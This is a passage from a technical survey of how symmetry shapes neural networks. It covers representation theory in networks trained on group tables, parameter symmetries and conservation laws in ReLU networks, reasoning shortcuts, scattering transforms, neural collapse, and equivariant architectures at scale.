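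For about half of the networks, the new account gave no useful guarantee either. In many of these, the heights differed from neuron to neuron or some of the pairs were missing. All of them still had neurons that used single irreps and were constant on cosets, so those two properties are not a complete explanation. Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not have been using the coset method. The results again appeared to support that method, so passing those tests is weak evidence for the coset account.

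### What training provably finds

These studies examined finished networks. The June 2026 theorem of He and colleagues, under which each squaring neuron settles on a single frequency, holds for any finite group, with irreps in place of frequencies. Within its irrep, a neuron's weights take a simple form. If the irrep has real matrices, then up to scale there are three vectors u, v and w such that the weights are:

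from x: v·ρ(x)u

from y: u·ρ(y)w

to z: v·ρ(z)w

In a cyclic group, the three vectors are arrows on a circle, and the weights become Gromov's cosine waves. The input phases are the angles from v to u and from u to w. They add up to the output phase, which is the angle from v to w. The nine neurons for S₃ also have this form, with v and w as corners of the triangle, apart from two minus signs that cancel. But the theorem allows v and w to point in any direction, so it does not show that training produces ρ-sets.

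The proof by He and colleagues shows that early training increases a quantity they call the energy, which measures how well a neuron's three lists of weights match in each irrep. They also showed that every point where training could stop at a mixture of irreps is either unstable or reachable only from a set of starting weights with probability zero.

The theorem assumes fixed weight lengths, an approximate loss, and training on the complete table. He and colleagues proved that training with the approximate loss stays close to training with the real loss only for a limited time, whereas the neuron settles on one irrep only in the limit of infinite time.

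In a second stage, the directions of the weights are frozen and a single shared scale grows. The loss then falls to zero if the network already gives the right answer the highest score for every pair. He and colleagues proved that this condition holds for commutative groups with an odd number of elements. For non-commutative groups they have only experiments, including one with a group of 21 elements. They leave training on part of the table, and therefore grokking, to future work.

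### Does symmetry cause generalisation?

Symmetry sometimes determines the form of a network's weights. Levine describes a theorem by Marchetti and colleagues about networks whose output doesn't change when a group shifts their input. If the function such a network computes determines its weights, up to a change of coordinates in each neuron, then each neuron's weights must form an irrep, up to a fixed linear map.

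Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, argue that a network in ordinary training generalises when it acquires the symmetries of its task. For modular addition, these are commutativity, x + y = y + x, and associativity, x + (y + z) = (x + y) + z. They divide grokking into memorisation, symmetry acquisition and a final stage in which the embeddings settle into a simple shape such as a circle.

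Hwang and Park measured symmetry by comparing a network's predictions on inputs that should have the same answer under the symmetry. In 20 runs per task, networks reached perfect test accuracy once the disagreement between these predictions fell below a characteristic level, though the boundary was not completely sharp. The same pattern appeared when networks predicted distances in a graph or compared people's ages and heights. A network trained on 80% of the addition table generalised without weight decay, which suggests that weight decay mainly tidies the representation after the network has generalised.

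A network that answers everything correctly has no disagreement to measure, so the threshold is partly another way of measuring accuracy. Hwang and Park provide better evidence for a causal role by showing that grokking happens sooner when the network is encouraged to respect the symmetry. But commutativity can't be enough by itself, because the modulo-23 network described earlier had it built in and still generalised fully only after a delay. Networks also learn to multiply permutations, which don't generally commute.

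Associativity gives a network more to work with. In any group table, the entries at three corners of a rectangle determine the fourth:

x′y′ = (x′y)(xy)⁻¹(xy′)

The right-hand side uses only the three known entries, so the rule holds whichever rows and columns they come from. A network trained on part of the table could use such relations to fill in the rest.

### Tables with no group behind them

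In *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a wider family of tables to see what happens without this structure. A Latin square is a grid in which every symbol appears exactly once in each row and column, as in a completed sudoku. Every group table is a Latin square, but most large Latin squares are not group tables, even after relabelling.

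Gu and colleagues started from addition modulo 97 and shuffled the rows, columns and symbols separately. The resulting operation is generally neither commutative nor associative. All 30 networks trained on these tables still memorised and then generalised, with a median accuracy of 100%. Another 24 networks, trained on Latin squares built at random, all ended below 0.14% accuracy on unseen entries, although guessing would give about 1%. Accuracy could fall below chance because repeating a symbol already seen in the same row or column is always wrong.

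This narrows Hwang and Park's claim. The equations x + y = y + x and x + (y + z) = (x + y) + z depend on how the elements are named, and the networks didn't need them to hold in that form. The shuffling preserves the hidden group structure, including the fact that three corners of a rectangle determine the fourth. The complexity of the formula didn't matter either. One shuffled table, written as a polynomial, had 9,118 terms, about as many as a random Latin square.

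Gu and colleagues also proved two results about large tables in which a fixed fraction of the entries is used for training. One concerns the networks that fit these entries with a margin of at least 1 using the smallest possible weights, an idealised version of where training with weight decay ends. For commutative groups, even the least accurate of these networks approaches 100% accuracy on the remaining entries as the table grows. The proof constructs a network with small weights that computes the whole table using a small number of waves. It then shows that networks with similarly small weights that fit the training entries are very unlikely to be wrong on a substantial share of the rest.

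The other result shows that no method can reliably fill in a large random Latin square, because too many squares are compatible with the visible entries. The bound is useful only for large tables. With 30% of the entries visible and a target accuracy of 50%, the table must have about 2,200 rows before the bound applies, so it does not by itself explain the failures at 97 rows.

Experiments with 64 elements tested cases between these extremes, with 30% of each table visible and six networks per table:

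| Table | Median accuracy on unseen entries |
|---|---|
| Six binary digits, each added modulo 2 | 100% |
| Addition modulo 64 | 94.9% |
| Turns and flips of a 32-sided polygon | 87.0% |
| Addition modulo 8 combined with a random 8×8 Latin square | 23.1% |

The polygon group is not commutative, so the theorem doesn't cover it. In partly random tables, networks often learned the regular part first. When Gu and colleagues combined addition modulo 2 with a random 32×32 square, the networks predicted the binary part of the answer with over 98% accuracy but got the full answer right no more often than chance.

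### Which representations training selects

A network can use any of several irreps to compute the same table, and which ones it learns varies between training runs. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on S₅, which has seven irreps. The sign and the standard irrep appeared most often, and the 6×6 irrep never appeared. The number of irreps learned also varied between runs, and transformers learned fewer than plain networks, despite having more weights.

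The size of the matrices doesn't explain these preferences. S₅ has another 4×4 irrep, the standard one multiplied by the sign, and the networks learned it much less often, even though it performs better for the same total size of weights. A plausible explanation from Wu and colleagues is that this irrep's smallest ρ-set has 10 vectors, compared with 5 for the standard one, so a complete set needs 100 neurons instead of 25. Across all the irreps of S₅, the smaller an irrep's smallest ρ-set, the more often the networks in Chughtai and colleagues' experiment learned it.

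He and colleagues found a different pattern in wide networks of squaring neurons trained on S₄, where neurons learned irreps with larger matrices more often. A neuron can reach a higher energy with a small irrep, but a d×d irrep has d² independent components, so random initialization favours larger irreps. This initial advantage usually determines which irrep the neuron learns. The two experiments used different groups, activation functions and training methods, and neither explanation predicts the probabilities in both.

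Levine's *Math for AI Safety* project states this as a precise open problem. For a fixed finite group, a network with one hidden layer starts with weights drawn from a normal distribution and is trained by gradient flow with weight decay. The irreps that appear in the trained network's outputs form a random subset of the group's irreps. The problem is to find the probability of each subset as a function of the hidden layer's width and the strength of the weight decay.

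He and colleagues solved a simpler version for commutative groups with an odd number of elements. In their idealised training, which has no weight decay, each neuron is equally likely to settle on any non-trivial irrep. For groups whose irreps include larger matrices, such as S₃, they list the distribution of neurons among irreps as an open problem.

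## ReLU networks in which many weight settings compute one function

Networks trained on the same group can learn different irreducible representations. Even networks that give the same output for every input can have different weights. The weights therefore include details that don't affect the function, and to infer a network's method from its weights, one must know which details those are.

### Swapping and rescaling neurons

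The absolute-value network f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has both of the standard symmetries. One is the swapping of neurons from the opening section. The other symmetry exists because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c. Multiplying the first neuron's input weight by c and dividing its output weight by c therefore changes nothing:

(1/c)·ReLU(cx) + ReLU(−x) = f(x)

With c = 1,000, the neuron has an input weight of 1,000 and an output weight of 0.001, and it contributes exactly what it did before. The size of a single weight is therefore a poor guide to a neuron's importance. The product of the two weights' sizes is a better guide, because rescaling doesn't change it.

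These symmetries are fairly harmless, since each neuron still responds to the same inputs. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) calls a weight setting identifiable if swapping and rescaling can produce every other setting that computes the same function. Earlier researchers had shown that almost all weight settings of a ReLU network with one hidden layer are identifiable.

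### Redundancies from stacking layers

Gegenfurtner and colleagues studied networks with two hidden layers, where neurons in the second can conceal what happens in the first. For example, take a network with inputs x and y that computes

ReLU(ReLU(x) − ReLU(y) − 1)

The first inner neuron switches on at x = 0, but the outer neuron stays off until x passes 1. Nothing in the output marks the point x = 0, so the inner neuron can switch on somewhere else if the outer bias compensates. For any t ≥ −1, the same function is

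ReLU(ReLU(x + t) − ReLU(y) − 1 − t)

If the second hidden layer has only one neuron, as here, a more drastic change is possible:

ReLU(ReLU(x − y) − ReLU(−y) − 1)

At x = 3 and y = −1, the original network computes 3 − 0 − 1 and the new version computes 4 − 1 − 1, and both equal 2. The two networks give the same output for every input, but a hidden neuron that responded to x alone now responds to the difference between x and y. A researcher who recorded the hidden neurons' outputs would therefore describe two different methods.

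Such cases are rare in networks whose first hidden layer is no wider than the input. Gegenfurtner and colleagues proved that, apart from exceptional weight settings, extra freedom arises in these networks in only three ways: a second-layer neuron is never active, one is always active, or every second-layer neuron hides the same first-layer boundary. All three can be detected from the signs of the second layer's weights and biases. With ten neurons in each hidden layer, their bound implies that at least 99% of weight settings are identifiable. Wider networks are much harder to analyse, because deciding whether two of them compute the same function is coNP-hard, meaning at least as hard as deciding whether a logical formula can never be true.

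With one more layer, a redundancy may not belong to any pair of neighbouring layers. A chain with one neuron per layer shows how:

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(1 − h₁), h₃ = ReLU(5 − h₂)

The function computed by any two neighbouring layers on their own determines their weights up to rescaling. In the full chain, however, h₁ is never negative, so h₂ always lies between 0 and 1 and the last neuron is always active. Its bias can therefore rise from 5 to 6 without changing the network's function, if the output bias offsets the increase. This freedom depends on all three layers, so examining them two at a time cannot reveal it.

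### A quantity that training cannot change

The rescaling symmetry limits where gradient flow can go. Consider one ReLU neuron with output weight a and a list of input weights w, which includes the bias as the weight of a constant input of 1. Rescaling doesn't change the function, so it doesn't change the loss L either:

L(cw, a/c) = L(w, a)

The right-hand side doesn't involve c, so the derivative of the left-hand side with respect to c must be zero. At c = 1 this gives

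w·(∂L/∂w) − a·(∂L/∂a) = 0

Gradient flow changes each weight at a rate equal to minus the slope of the loss, so dw/dt = −∂L/∂w and da/dt = −∂L/∂a. Writing |w|² for the sum of the squared input weights,

d(|w|² − a²)/dt = 2w·(dw/dt) − 2a·(da/dt) = −2(w·(∂L/∂w) − a·(∂L/∂a)) = 0

The squared size of the input weights minus the square of the output weight therefore stays constant, whatever the training data. The same law keeps a² − b² constant in the two-layer linear network.

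This law determines which of the rescaled copies training reaches. Suppose a neuron must have |w|·a = 4 in the trained network. It ends with |w| = a = 2 if |w|² − a² was 0 at the start, and with |w| = 4 and a = 1 if that difference was 15.

In *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, Nguyen and Montúfar (2026) derive the corresponding law for neurons that raise their input to the power r: |w|² − r·a² stays constant. The squaring neurons in modular addition follow a version of this law with r = 2, in which the square of a wave's input size minus twice the square of its output size stays constant in the equations for early training.

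Ordinary training only approximates gradient flow, so these quantities can drift. Nguyen and Montúfar tracked the equivalent quantities in a language model's attention layers and found that these stayed roughly constant while the model learned, but some drifted during long training. Weight decay shrinks |w|² − a² towards zero because it shrinks both terms at the same rate.

### Symmetries without a conserved quantity

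Noether's theorem in physics is roughly that every continuous symmetry of a system produces a conserved quantity. Under gradient flow, however, some continuous symmetries don't produce one. Swapping neurons doesn't either, because a swap is a single jump rather than a continuous change.

At each weight setting, a continuous symmetry gives a direction in which the loss doesn't change, and gradient flow moves at right angles to it. If some function of the weights increases fastest in this direction at every weight setting, gradient flow conserves that function. For rescaling, the function is half of |w|² − a². A rotation has no such function, because a function that increased all the way around a circle would have a higher value after a full turn, when the weights are back where they started.

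Nguyen and Montúfar proved that every conserved quantity comes from a symmetry, but that a symmetry need not produce a conserved quantity. Their example is a two-layer linear network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs. It has four independent continuous symmetries but only three independent conserved quantities, and none corresponds to the rotation of the hidden signals. When a symmetry has no corresponding conserved quantity, the starting values of the conserved quantities are not enough to determine which solution training reaches.

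The shift by t in the earlier example produces no conserved quantity either. It raises the inner bias at rate 1 and lowers the outer bias at rate v, where v is the weight between the two neurons. A matching function would have to change with the outer bias at a rate that depends on v without itself depending on v, which is impossible. Gegenfurtner and colleagues proved this in general. They also found that groups of always-active neurons do produce conserved quantities, but only while the neurons remain always active.

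The list of known symmetries may be incomplete. *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that searches for symmetries automatically and found some in pretrained transformers. The paper also describes symmetries that preserve the outputs only on a particular batch of examples. If a hidden layer has more neurons than the batch has examples, one neuron can usually change freely while the output weights of others change to cancel the effect. The resulting networks agree on those examples but can differ elsewhere, like f and g in the opening section.

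### The same function with different hidden signals

Researchers often compare networks with each other, or with brains, by measuring which inputs produce similar internal signals. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) examined how much these similarities can vary while the network's function stays fixed. For networks with one hidden layer, it proved that a broad class of symmetries affects the hidden signals only by adding, duplicating or rescaling features.

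Adding one neuron can greatly change how similar the hidden signals for two inputs are. In f, the inputs 1 and −1 activate different neurons, so their hidden signals are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a cosine similarity of 0. Adding a third neuron that computes ReLU(10x + 20) and has an output weight of zero leaves the function unchanged, but the signals become (1, 0, 30) and (0, 1, 10), with a similarity of 0.99.

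Theiss and colleagues found the same effect in networks that compute exclusive or, which is 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. The correlation between two wide networks' patterns of similarity can be near zero when they compute exactly the same function and high when they compute different ones.

The freedom to change a network's weights without changing its function grows with width, up to a limit that doesn't depend on the function. For ten images in general position, 44 neurons beyond the minimum are enough to bring the correlation between the network's pattern of similarities and any chosen pattern as close as desired to 1 or −1. A close match between a network and a brain recording is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that the two compute the same thing.

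Theiss and colleagues proved that such weights exist but did not prove that training finds them. They also showed that, under certain conditions, which their exclusive-or solutions meet, choosing the weights with the smallest sum of squares removes the ambiguity. This choice eliminates idle features and scales the others by how much they contribute to the function, which makes the similarities unique and independent of the network's width. Braun and colleagues had found the same for linear networks, where low error on new data doesn't narrow the choice of hidden signals.

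Ordinary training may not lead to this choice, because gradient flow without weight decay conserves |w|² − a². For the idle neuron in the example, this quantity is 10² + 20² = 500, so |w|² can never fall below 500. Small starting weights or weight decay would avoid the problem.

### What a theory can hope to predict

A theory that ignores the starting weights can't predict the final value of every weight, but it can predict whatever the symmetries preserve. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, this includes each boundary where the function's slope changes and the size of the change. The function f has one boundary, at 0, where its slope rises by 2. If the theory includes the starting weights, it can use the conserved quantities to determine the neurons' scales. To predict the similarities between hidden signals, it also needs a reason to expect small weights.

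The successful theories in earlier sections stay within these limits. The theory of word embeddings predicts the inner products between word vectors, which stay the same if all the vectors rotate together. The margin theorem for modular addition fixes the total size of the weights but not the order of the neurons.

For the same reason, a finding about one network's hidden signals may not apply to another network that computes the same function. For example, deleting the idle neuron changes many similarities without changing any outputs.

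### Right answers from wrong concepts

A symmetry of the task can create a similar ambiguity. In a neurosymbolic system, a network recognises concepts in its input and a fixed rule turns them into an answer. Training often checks only the answer. If the task is to decide whether two objects have the same colour, a network that calls every red object blue and every blue object red still gets every answer right. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut, and it causes errors when another task uses the same concepts.

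*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) describes many shortcuts as symmetries, which are relabellings of the concepts that turn every valid solution into another valid one. In some cases, setting a single concept by hand rules out all the wrong solutions. If the rule has independent parts, each ambiguous part needs its own concept set by hand.

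In *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, Xu (2026) points out that their definition applies one relabelling to every concept, which makes no sense for a mixture of colours and shapes. Xu instead gives each concept its own relabelling. For a rule that two objects must match in colour, shape and material, these relabellings connect all 12 valid solutions. Xu trained 20 models on this rule with deliberately noisy artificial inputs. In about two thirds of 30,000 tests, the models got at least one concept wrong but still reached the right answer.

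Xu also trained networks on pairs of handwritten digits, with only the sum or the product of each pair as the label. Some models used one network for both positions, and others used a separate one for each. Every row in the table covers ten models and 20,000 tests.

| Task | Networks | Both digits right | Wrong digits, right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | One shared | 19,353 | 0 | 647 |
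| Product | One shared | 19,398 | 94 | 508 |
| Sum | Two separate | 19,312 | 1 | 687 |
| Product | Two separate | 19,264 | 101 | 635 |

In the only shortcut for sums, a model swapped two digits, reading 2 and 7 as 7 and 2. A network can't make this swap consistently, because it would then read 2 + 2 as 7 + 7. No relabelling of the digits works for every sum or every product, so the symmetries here connect only pairs with the same answer.

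All 195 shortcuts for products occurred when the true product was zero. If one digit is 0, the other can be anything, so a model can read 0 × 1 as 0 × 3 without penalty. For any other product, at least two errors have to cancel. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 played the role of 0, all 33 shortcuts occurred when the answer was 7.

Symmetry shows where such failures are possible but doesn't predict where they will occur. Among the sums and products, 49 answers can come from more than one pair of digits, but the shared networks took shortcuts at only one of them. Many of these shortcuts may be ordinary misreadings that the rule doesn't catch. Random errors at the models' own error rates would produce about 6.2 shortcuts per model, and Xu observed 9.4.

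Labelling some of the concepts did not reduce the number of shortcuts in this case. When Xu supplied the true digits for a quarter of the training pairs whose product was zero, the models made 101 shortcuts, compared with 94 without the labels. Xu attributes this to the networks having already learned to recognise the digits from the other pairs.

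## Image classifiers and translation symmetry

An image classifier's answer should not change when the image is shifted, as in the earlier example of the cat. Convolutional networks have this symmetry built into their architecture, at least approximately. According to The Gradient's *Shape, Symmetries, and Structure*, the design is over 40 years old and means a network doesn't have to learn what a dog looks like at every location in a picture.

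### Convolution and pooling on eight numbers

A convolution applies the same few weights, called a filter, at every position in a signal. In this example, the signal is eight numbers arranged in a ring, so a number shifted off one end returns at the other. The filter subtracts each number's left-hand neighbour from it. After ReLU, pooling keeps only the larger number in each pair of positions.

| | Original | Shifted by one | Shifted by two |
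|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 0 3 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 3 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 3 1 0 0 |
| After the filter | 0 0 3 −2 −1 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 3 −2 −1 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 3 −2 −1 0 |
| After ReLU | 0 0 3 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 3 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 3 0 0 0 |
| After pooling | 0 3 0 0 | 0 3 0 0 | 0 0 3 0 |

The filter and ReLU detect an upward step. When the input shifts, their output shifts by the same amount, so the layer is equivariant. Pooling makes the output nearly invariant. The first shift doesn't change the pooled output, and the second moves it by one place. Taking the largest of all eight numbers would make the output exactly invariant, since it would be 3 after any shift, but would discard all information about where the step was.

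A general linear layer from eight numbers to eight has 64 weights, but an equivariant one has only eight free weights. This is because its response to a single 1 in the first position determines its response to a 1 anywhere else. The weights form a circulant matrix, like the one for the months of the year, and its eigenvectors are again waves. The filter above has only two non-zero weights because it is also local, so each output depends only on neighbouring positions. Theorists also use locality and equivariance to predict the output of some image generators.

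### Fixed wavelets instead of learned filters

In 2012 the mathematician Stéphane Mallat introduced the scattering transform, a convolutional network whose filters need no training. A simpler way to get invariance to shifts is to describe an image by the strengths of the sine waves that make it up, because a shift changes only their phases. But shapes in images also stretch and bend, as a handwritten digit does from one writer to the next, and even a slight stretch can change those strengths completely. If a fine texture repeats 100 times across an image, a 1% stretch reduces that to about 99, and the strength moves from one wave to another.

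A wavelet is a short ripple that responds to a band of frequencies, and the band is wider for finer ripples. A small stretch therefore leaves most of the texture's strength within the same band. The scattering transform convolves the image with wavelets of several sizes and orientations, takes absolute values, and averages the result over a neighbourhood. This averaging discards how the responses were arranged, so the transform recovers some of that information by applying a second set of wavelets before it averages. With ⋆ for convolution and ψ and ψ′ for two wavelets, the outputs are:

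first order: average of |x ⋆ ψ|

second order: average of ||x ⋆ ψ| ⋆ ψ′|

Mallat proved that a small deformation of the image changes a scattering network's output by at most an amount proportional to the size of the deformation. Small shifts and deformations also move the output approximately along straight lines, so a linear classifier can learn to ignore them. *Mathematics of Deep Learning* (Vidal, Bruna and colleagues, 2017) cites scattering networks as a class for which stability and local invariance have been proved, while the invariances of deep networks in general still lacked a mathematical explanation.

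On handwritten digits and photographs of textures, a simple classifier applied to the outputs of a scattering transform does nearly as well as a fully trained network. *Deep Roto-Translation Scattering for Object Classification* (2014) reports that the version designed only for shifts was too weak for photographs of objects, which are harder to classify, and that adding wavelets over angles made it comparable to the unsupervised learning methods of the time. Networks trained with labels were still more accurate.

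### What one learned dictionary adds

The gap is large on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Zarka, Thiry and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning*, set out to find where it comes from. They kept the wavelets fixed and inserted a single learned matrix D, the dictionary, between the scattering transform and the classifier. Its 2,048 columns are patterns of scattering outputs. At each image position, the network describes the list of scattering outputs β as a combination of a few of these patterns, with non-negative amounts α that minimise

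½|β − Dα|² + λ·(sum of the amounts)

The second term penalizes the use of each pattern, so the network uses a pattern only if it accounts for enough of β. If β is (3, 0.4), each pattern is a single coordinate and λ is 0.5, the best amounts are 2.5 and 0, so the second pattern is not used. When patterns overlap, the network reaches the minimum in 12 steps, each an ordinary ReLU layer built from D.

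The table gives top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct class is among the five with the highest scores. AlexNet is the convolutional network whose success on ImageNet in 2012 made deep learning popular.

| Method | Classifier with two hidden layers | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Scattering alone | 65.3% | 44.7% |
| Scattering and dictionary | 81.0% | 73.7% |
| AlexNet | 79.1% | – |

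Earlier researchers had regained about as much accuracy by adding three ordinary learned layers, but nobody could explain what those layers computed, whereas the dictionary's operation is explicit. On average it used about 4% of its patterns at a time, and the error in its reconstruction Dα was about half the size of β. Passing this reconstruction to the classifier in place of α still gave 79.3% accuracy, so most of what the dictionary removed was variation within classes that did not help to distinguish one class from another.

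Mathematics can therefore specify in advance how to handle small shifts and deformations, but the network has to learn from labels which of the remaining patterns matter. "One learned dictionary" somewhat understates the learning, since the better classifier also has two trained hidden layers of 4,096 neurons each. The linear column, where the dictionary adds 29 points, is cleaner evidence. Even with the dictionary, the score is well below the 94.1% of ResNet-152, a much deeper trained network.

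Each ReLU layer uses D twice. When Zarka and colleagues let training choose a separate matrix for one of these uses, accuracy rose to 83.7%, but the layers no longer minimised the expression above, so that expression no longer explained what they computed. Even with a single D, the theorem that guarantees convergence does not apply, because it requires the number of active patterns times their largest overlap to be below 1/2, and in the trained network this product was about 60. The 12 steps still converged, with a relative error of 0.02.

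### Random weights with a learned covariance

*A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (Guth, Ménard and colleagues, 2023) proposes the rainbow model, which describes all learned layers together. Two training runs give different weights, even after the neurons are reordered, so the model describes each layer by a probability distribution for its weights that the runs share.

Suppose that each neuron in a very wide first layer gets its weights by an independent draw from the same distribution. The inner product of the hidden signals for two images, divided by the number of neurons, is then an average over many draws, so it is nearly the same in every such network. If two networks have the same inner products, their hidden signals can differ only by a rotation. To compensate, the model applies the same rotation to the second layer's weight distribution before drawing weights from it. Repeating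 the argument layer by layer, Guth and colleagues proved that all sufficiently wide networks of this kind compute nearly the same function.

In the simplest version, the weights follow a normal distribution with mean zero, and a covariance matrix C describes how a neuron's weights vary together. For a neuron with two inputs, a C with 1 in every entry makes the two weights equal in every draw, so the layer responds only to the sum of the inputs. For ordinary random starting weights, C gives every direction the same variance. The weight matrix of a trained layer is then G·C^(1/2), where G is random noise and C contains everything learned in training.

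Guth and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Their network had seven hidden layers and used fixed wavelets for all spatial filtering, so training determined only how to combine the channels. They estimated the covariances from a single trained network, then drew new weights one layer at a time, rotating each distribution to fit the layer before it.

| Network (at the largest width tested) | Accuracy on new images |
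|---|---|
| Trained | 92% |
| Sampled, with the classifier retrained | 89% |
| Sampled, with the original classifier rotated to fit | 85% |

Most comparable methods without learned features score below 83%, but Guth and colleagues cite one that reaches 90%, so the accuracy of the sampled networks is weaker evidence for the model than it first appears. The group's measurements during training support the model more directly. Training stretched the cloud of neuron weights along a few directions, the strongest first, and hardly changed the neurons' positions relative to one another. Undoing the stretch approximately recovers the random starting weights. In a smaller network with 128 neurons in a layer, about 30 directions were enough to maintain its accuracy.

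If the model holds, it is a mistake to look for the meaning of a single neuron in such a network, because each neuron is a random draw and the network has learned only the distribution. But the model fits narrower networks less well, and on ImageNet it fails at the widths engineers use, where researchers have found some neurons that specialise in recognisable things. Ordinary convolutional networks also learn filters that respond most strongly to particular orientations, and these do not fit a single normal distribution.

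The model also does not replace training, because its covariances come from a trained network. Guth and colleagues could partly predict these covariances without labels by assuming that each layer favours the directions in which the previous layer's signals vary most. The predictions were almost perfect in early layers and less accurate in deeper ones.

### Neural collapse in the last layer

The arrangement is much simpler at the end of the network, where the labels have the most influence. In 2020 Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho trained standard image classifiers long after they had stopped making errors on the training images, and found a pattern they named neural collapse. The last hidden signals for all the training images of one class gather around a single point, the class average. These averages move to equal distances from their common centre and equal distances from one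 another. The output weights for each class line up with its average as measured from that centre, so the network in effect chooses the class with the nearest average.

A short calculation shows that the classes are then as far apart as they can be. If every two of K arrows of length 1 have an inner product of c, the squared length of their sum is K + K(K − 1)c. Since this cannot be negative, c is at least −1/(K − 1), and the collapsed network reaches that limit. The averages of three classes form an equilateral triangle, and with ten classes the angle between any two averages is about 96°. The symmetry behind this shape is that relabeling the classes doesn't change the loss when each class has the same number of examples. The same shape appeared in networks that multiply permutations, where it was the five evenly spaced points for S₅.

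The proofs use a simplified model that leaves out the images and treats the last hidden signals as numbers that training can adjust freely, with weight decay on both the signals and the output weights. They show that when the classes are equal in size, every solution with the lowest loss has the collapsed arrangement. Zhu and colleagues proved in 2021 that if the signals have more dimensions than there are classes, every other point where the gradient is zero is unstable, so gradient descent has no bad solution to settle in. They also fixed the output weights in the collapsed arrangement before training and lost no accuracy, so the last layer is one of the few parts of an image classifier that a formula can replace. When some classes have far fewer examples than others, the theory predicts that the output weights for the rare classes can merge.

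Because the model contains no images, it makes the same prediction when the labels are random, and large networks can fit random labels. Neural collapse therefore describes how a network stores the labels of its training images without explaining why it classifies new images correctly.

### Does building in a symmetry pay?

Convolution builds in symmetry under shifts, and mathematicians know how to build in rotations, reflections and many other symmetry groups. The alternative is data augmentation, in which engineers train an unconstrained network on transformed copies of the examples. Google DeepMind's protein-structure model AlphaFold 2 used a built-in symmetry, while its successor, AlphaFold 3, used data augmentation. The Gradient suggests that learning a symmetry may work better when training data are plentiful relative to the symmetry's complexity, while exceptionally complex symmetries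 would still have to be built in.

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, compared the two approaches on simulated scenes in which three to ten rigid objects fall and collide. One network was a standard transformer. The other was a transformer that is equivariant under all rotations, reflections and shifts of space. With little data the equivariant network was far better, but augmentation closed this gap if training repeated the data thousands of times. With practically unlimited data, the lowest test loss for a training budget of C arithmetic operations followed these curves:

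standard: 1.03 / C^0.268

equivariant: 0.14 / C^0.236

The equivariant network's loss is lower by a factor of about 2.3 at the smallest budget tested, 10¹⁶ operations, and 1.8 at the largest, 10¹⁹. If extended, the curves would eventually cross, but the difference between their exponents is within the margin of error, and Brehmer and colleagues treat the advantage as constant. They measured compute in operations rather than hours, and the equivariant network used its hardware less efficiently, so some of the advantage could disappear in practice.

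The advantage grew on molecules. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million molecular structures to predict energies and the forces on atoms. The loss again fell as a power of the training budget, with an exponent that depended on the architecture.

| Network | How it represents geometry | Exponent |
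|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Raw relative positions | 0.14 |
| EGNN | Vectors that rotate with the molecule | 0.17 |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles | 0.26 |
| eSEN | Higher-order irreducible representations | 0.40 |

Ten times as much computation reduces the loss by about 28% with the first exponent and 60% with the last. Training the unconstrained network with an added loss penalty for breaking the symmetry did not improve its exponent. Symmetry alone cannot explain all the differences in the table, because EGNN and eSEN both respect rotations exactly, yet their exponents differ by more than a factor of two. Part of the gain must come from how much geometric detail the equivariant layers can carry. Raising the order of the representations within eSEN also improved its exponent.

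The comparison also depends on the choice of unconstrained network. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used one that passed messages between nearby atoms, because they found plain transformers unstable on this task. In *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, however, Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a plain transformer with a billion parameters by having it predict rounded values first and exact ones afterwards. With the same data and training computation, its accuracy was competitive with a physics-based network's on certain measures. The transformer received only coordinates, atom types and overall properties such as charge, yet its attention between atoms weakened with distance r, roughly as 1/r² in early layers, like electrostatic force, and as 1/r in later ones, like electrostatic energy.

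For images, the strongest recent argument for building symmetry into networks is that it reduces the computation they need. Suppose mirroring an image swaps two channels of a layer. An equivariant weight matrix for these channels must have rows (a, b) and (b, a), and applying it takes four multiplications. If the network instead stores the sum and difference of the channels, the matrix multiplies the sum by a + b and the difference by a − b, which takes only two multiplications. *Flopping for FLOPs* (2025) applies this to several modern architectures and reports comparable or better ImageNet accuracy for half the arithmetic as the networks grow.

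*Quick ViTs* (Nordström, Edstedt and colleagues, 2025) extended it to the eight turns and flips of a square. Sorting the channels by the group's five irreducible representations reduces 64 multiplications to 12. The paper's largest networks, which use such layers only in the earlier part, matched the accuracy of ordinary vision transformers with about 40% less arithmetic.

### How closely networks learn a symmetry

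Researchers can measure whether a network has learned a symmetry from data. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) does this using the rate at which a network's output departs from perfect equivariance as the input begins to move. By this measure, network size, the amount of data and the training recipe can matter more than the architecture. Even networks designed for equivariance lose some of it at their activation functions. The main cause is aliasing, in which a function such as ReLU creates detail too fine for the pixel grid, and this detail reappears as false, coarser patterns that do not move with the image. In every class of model, learned equivariance was weaker on new images than on training images.

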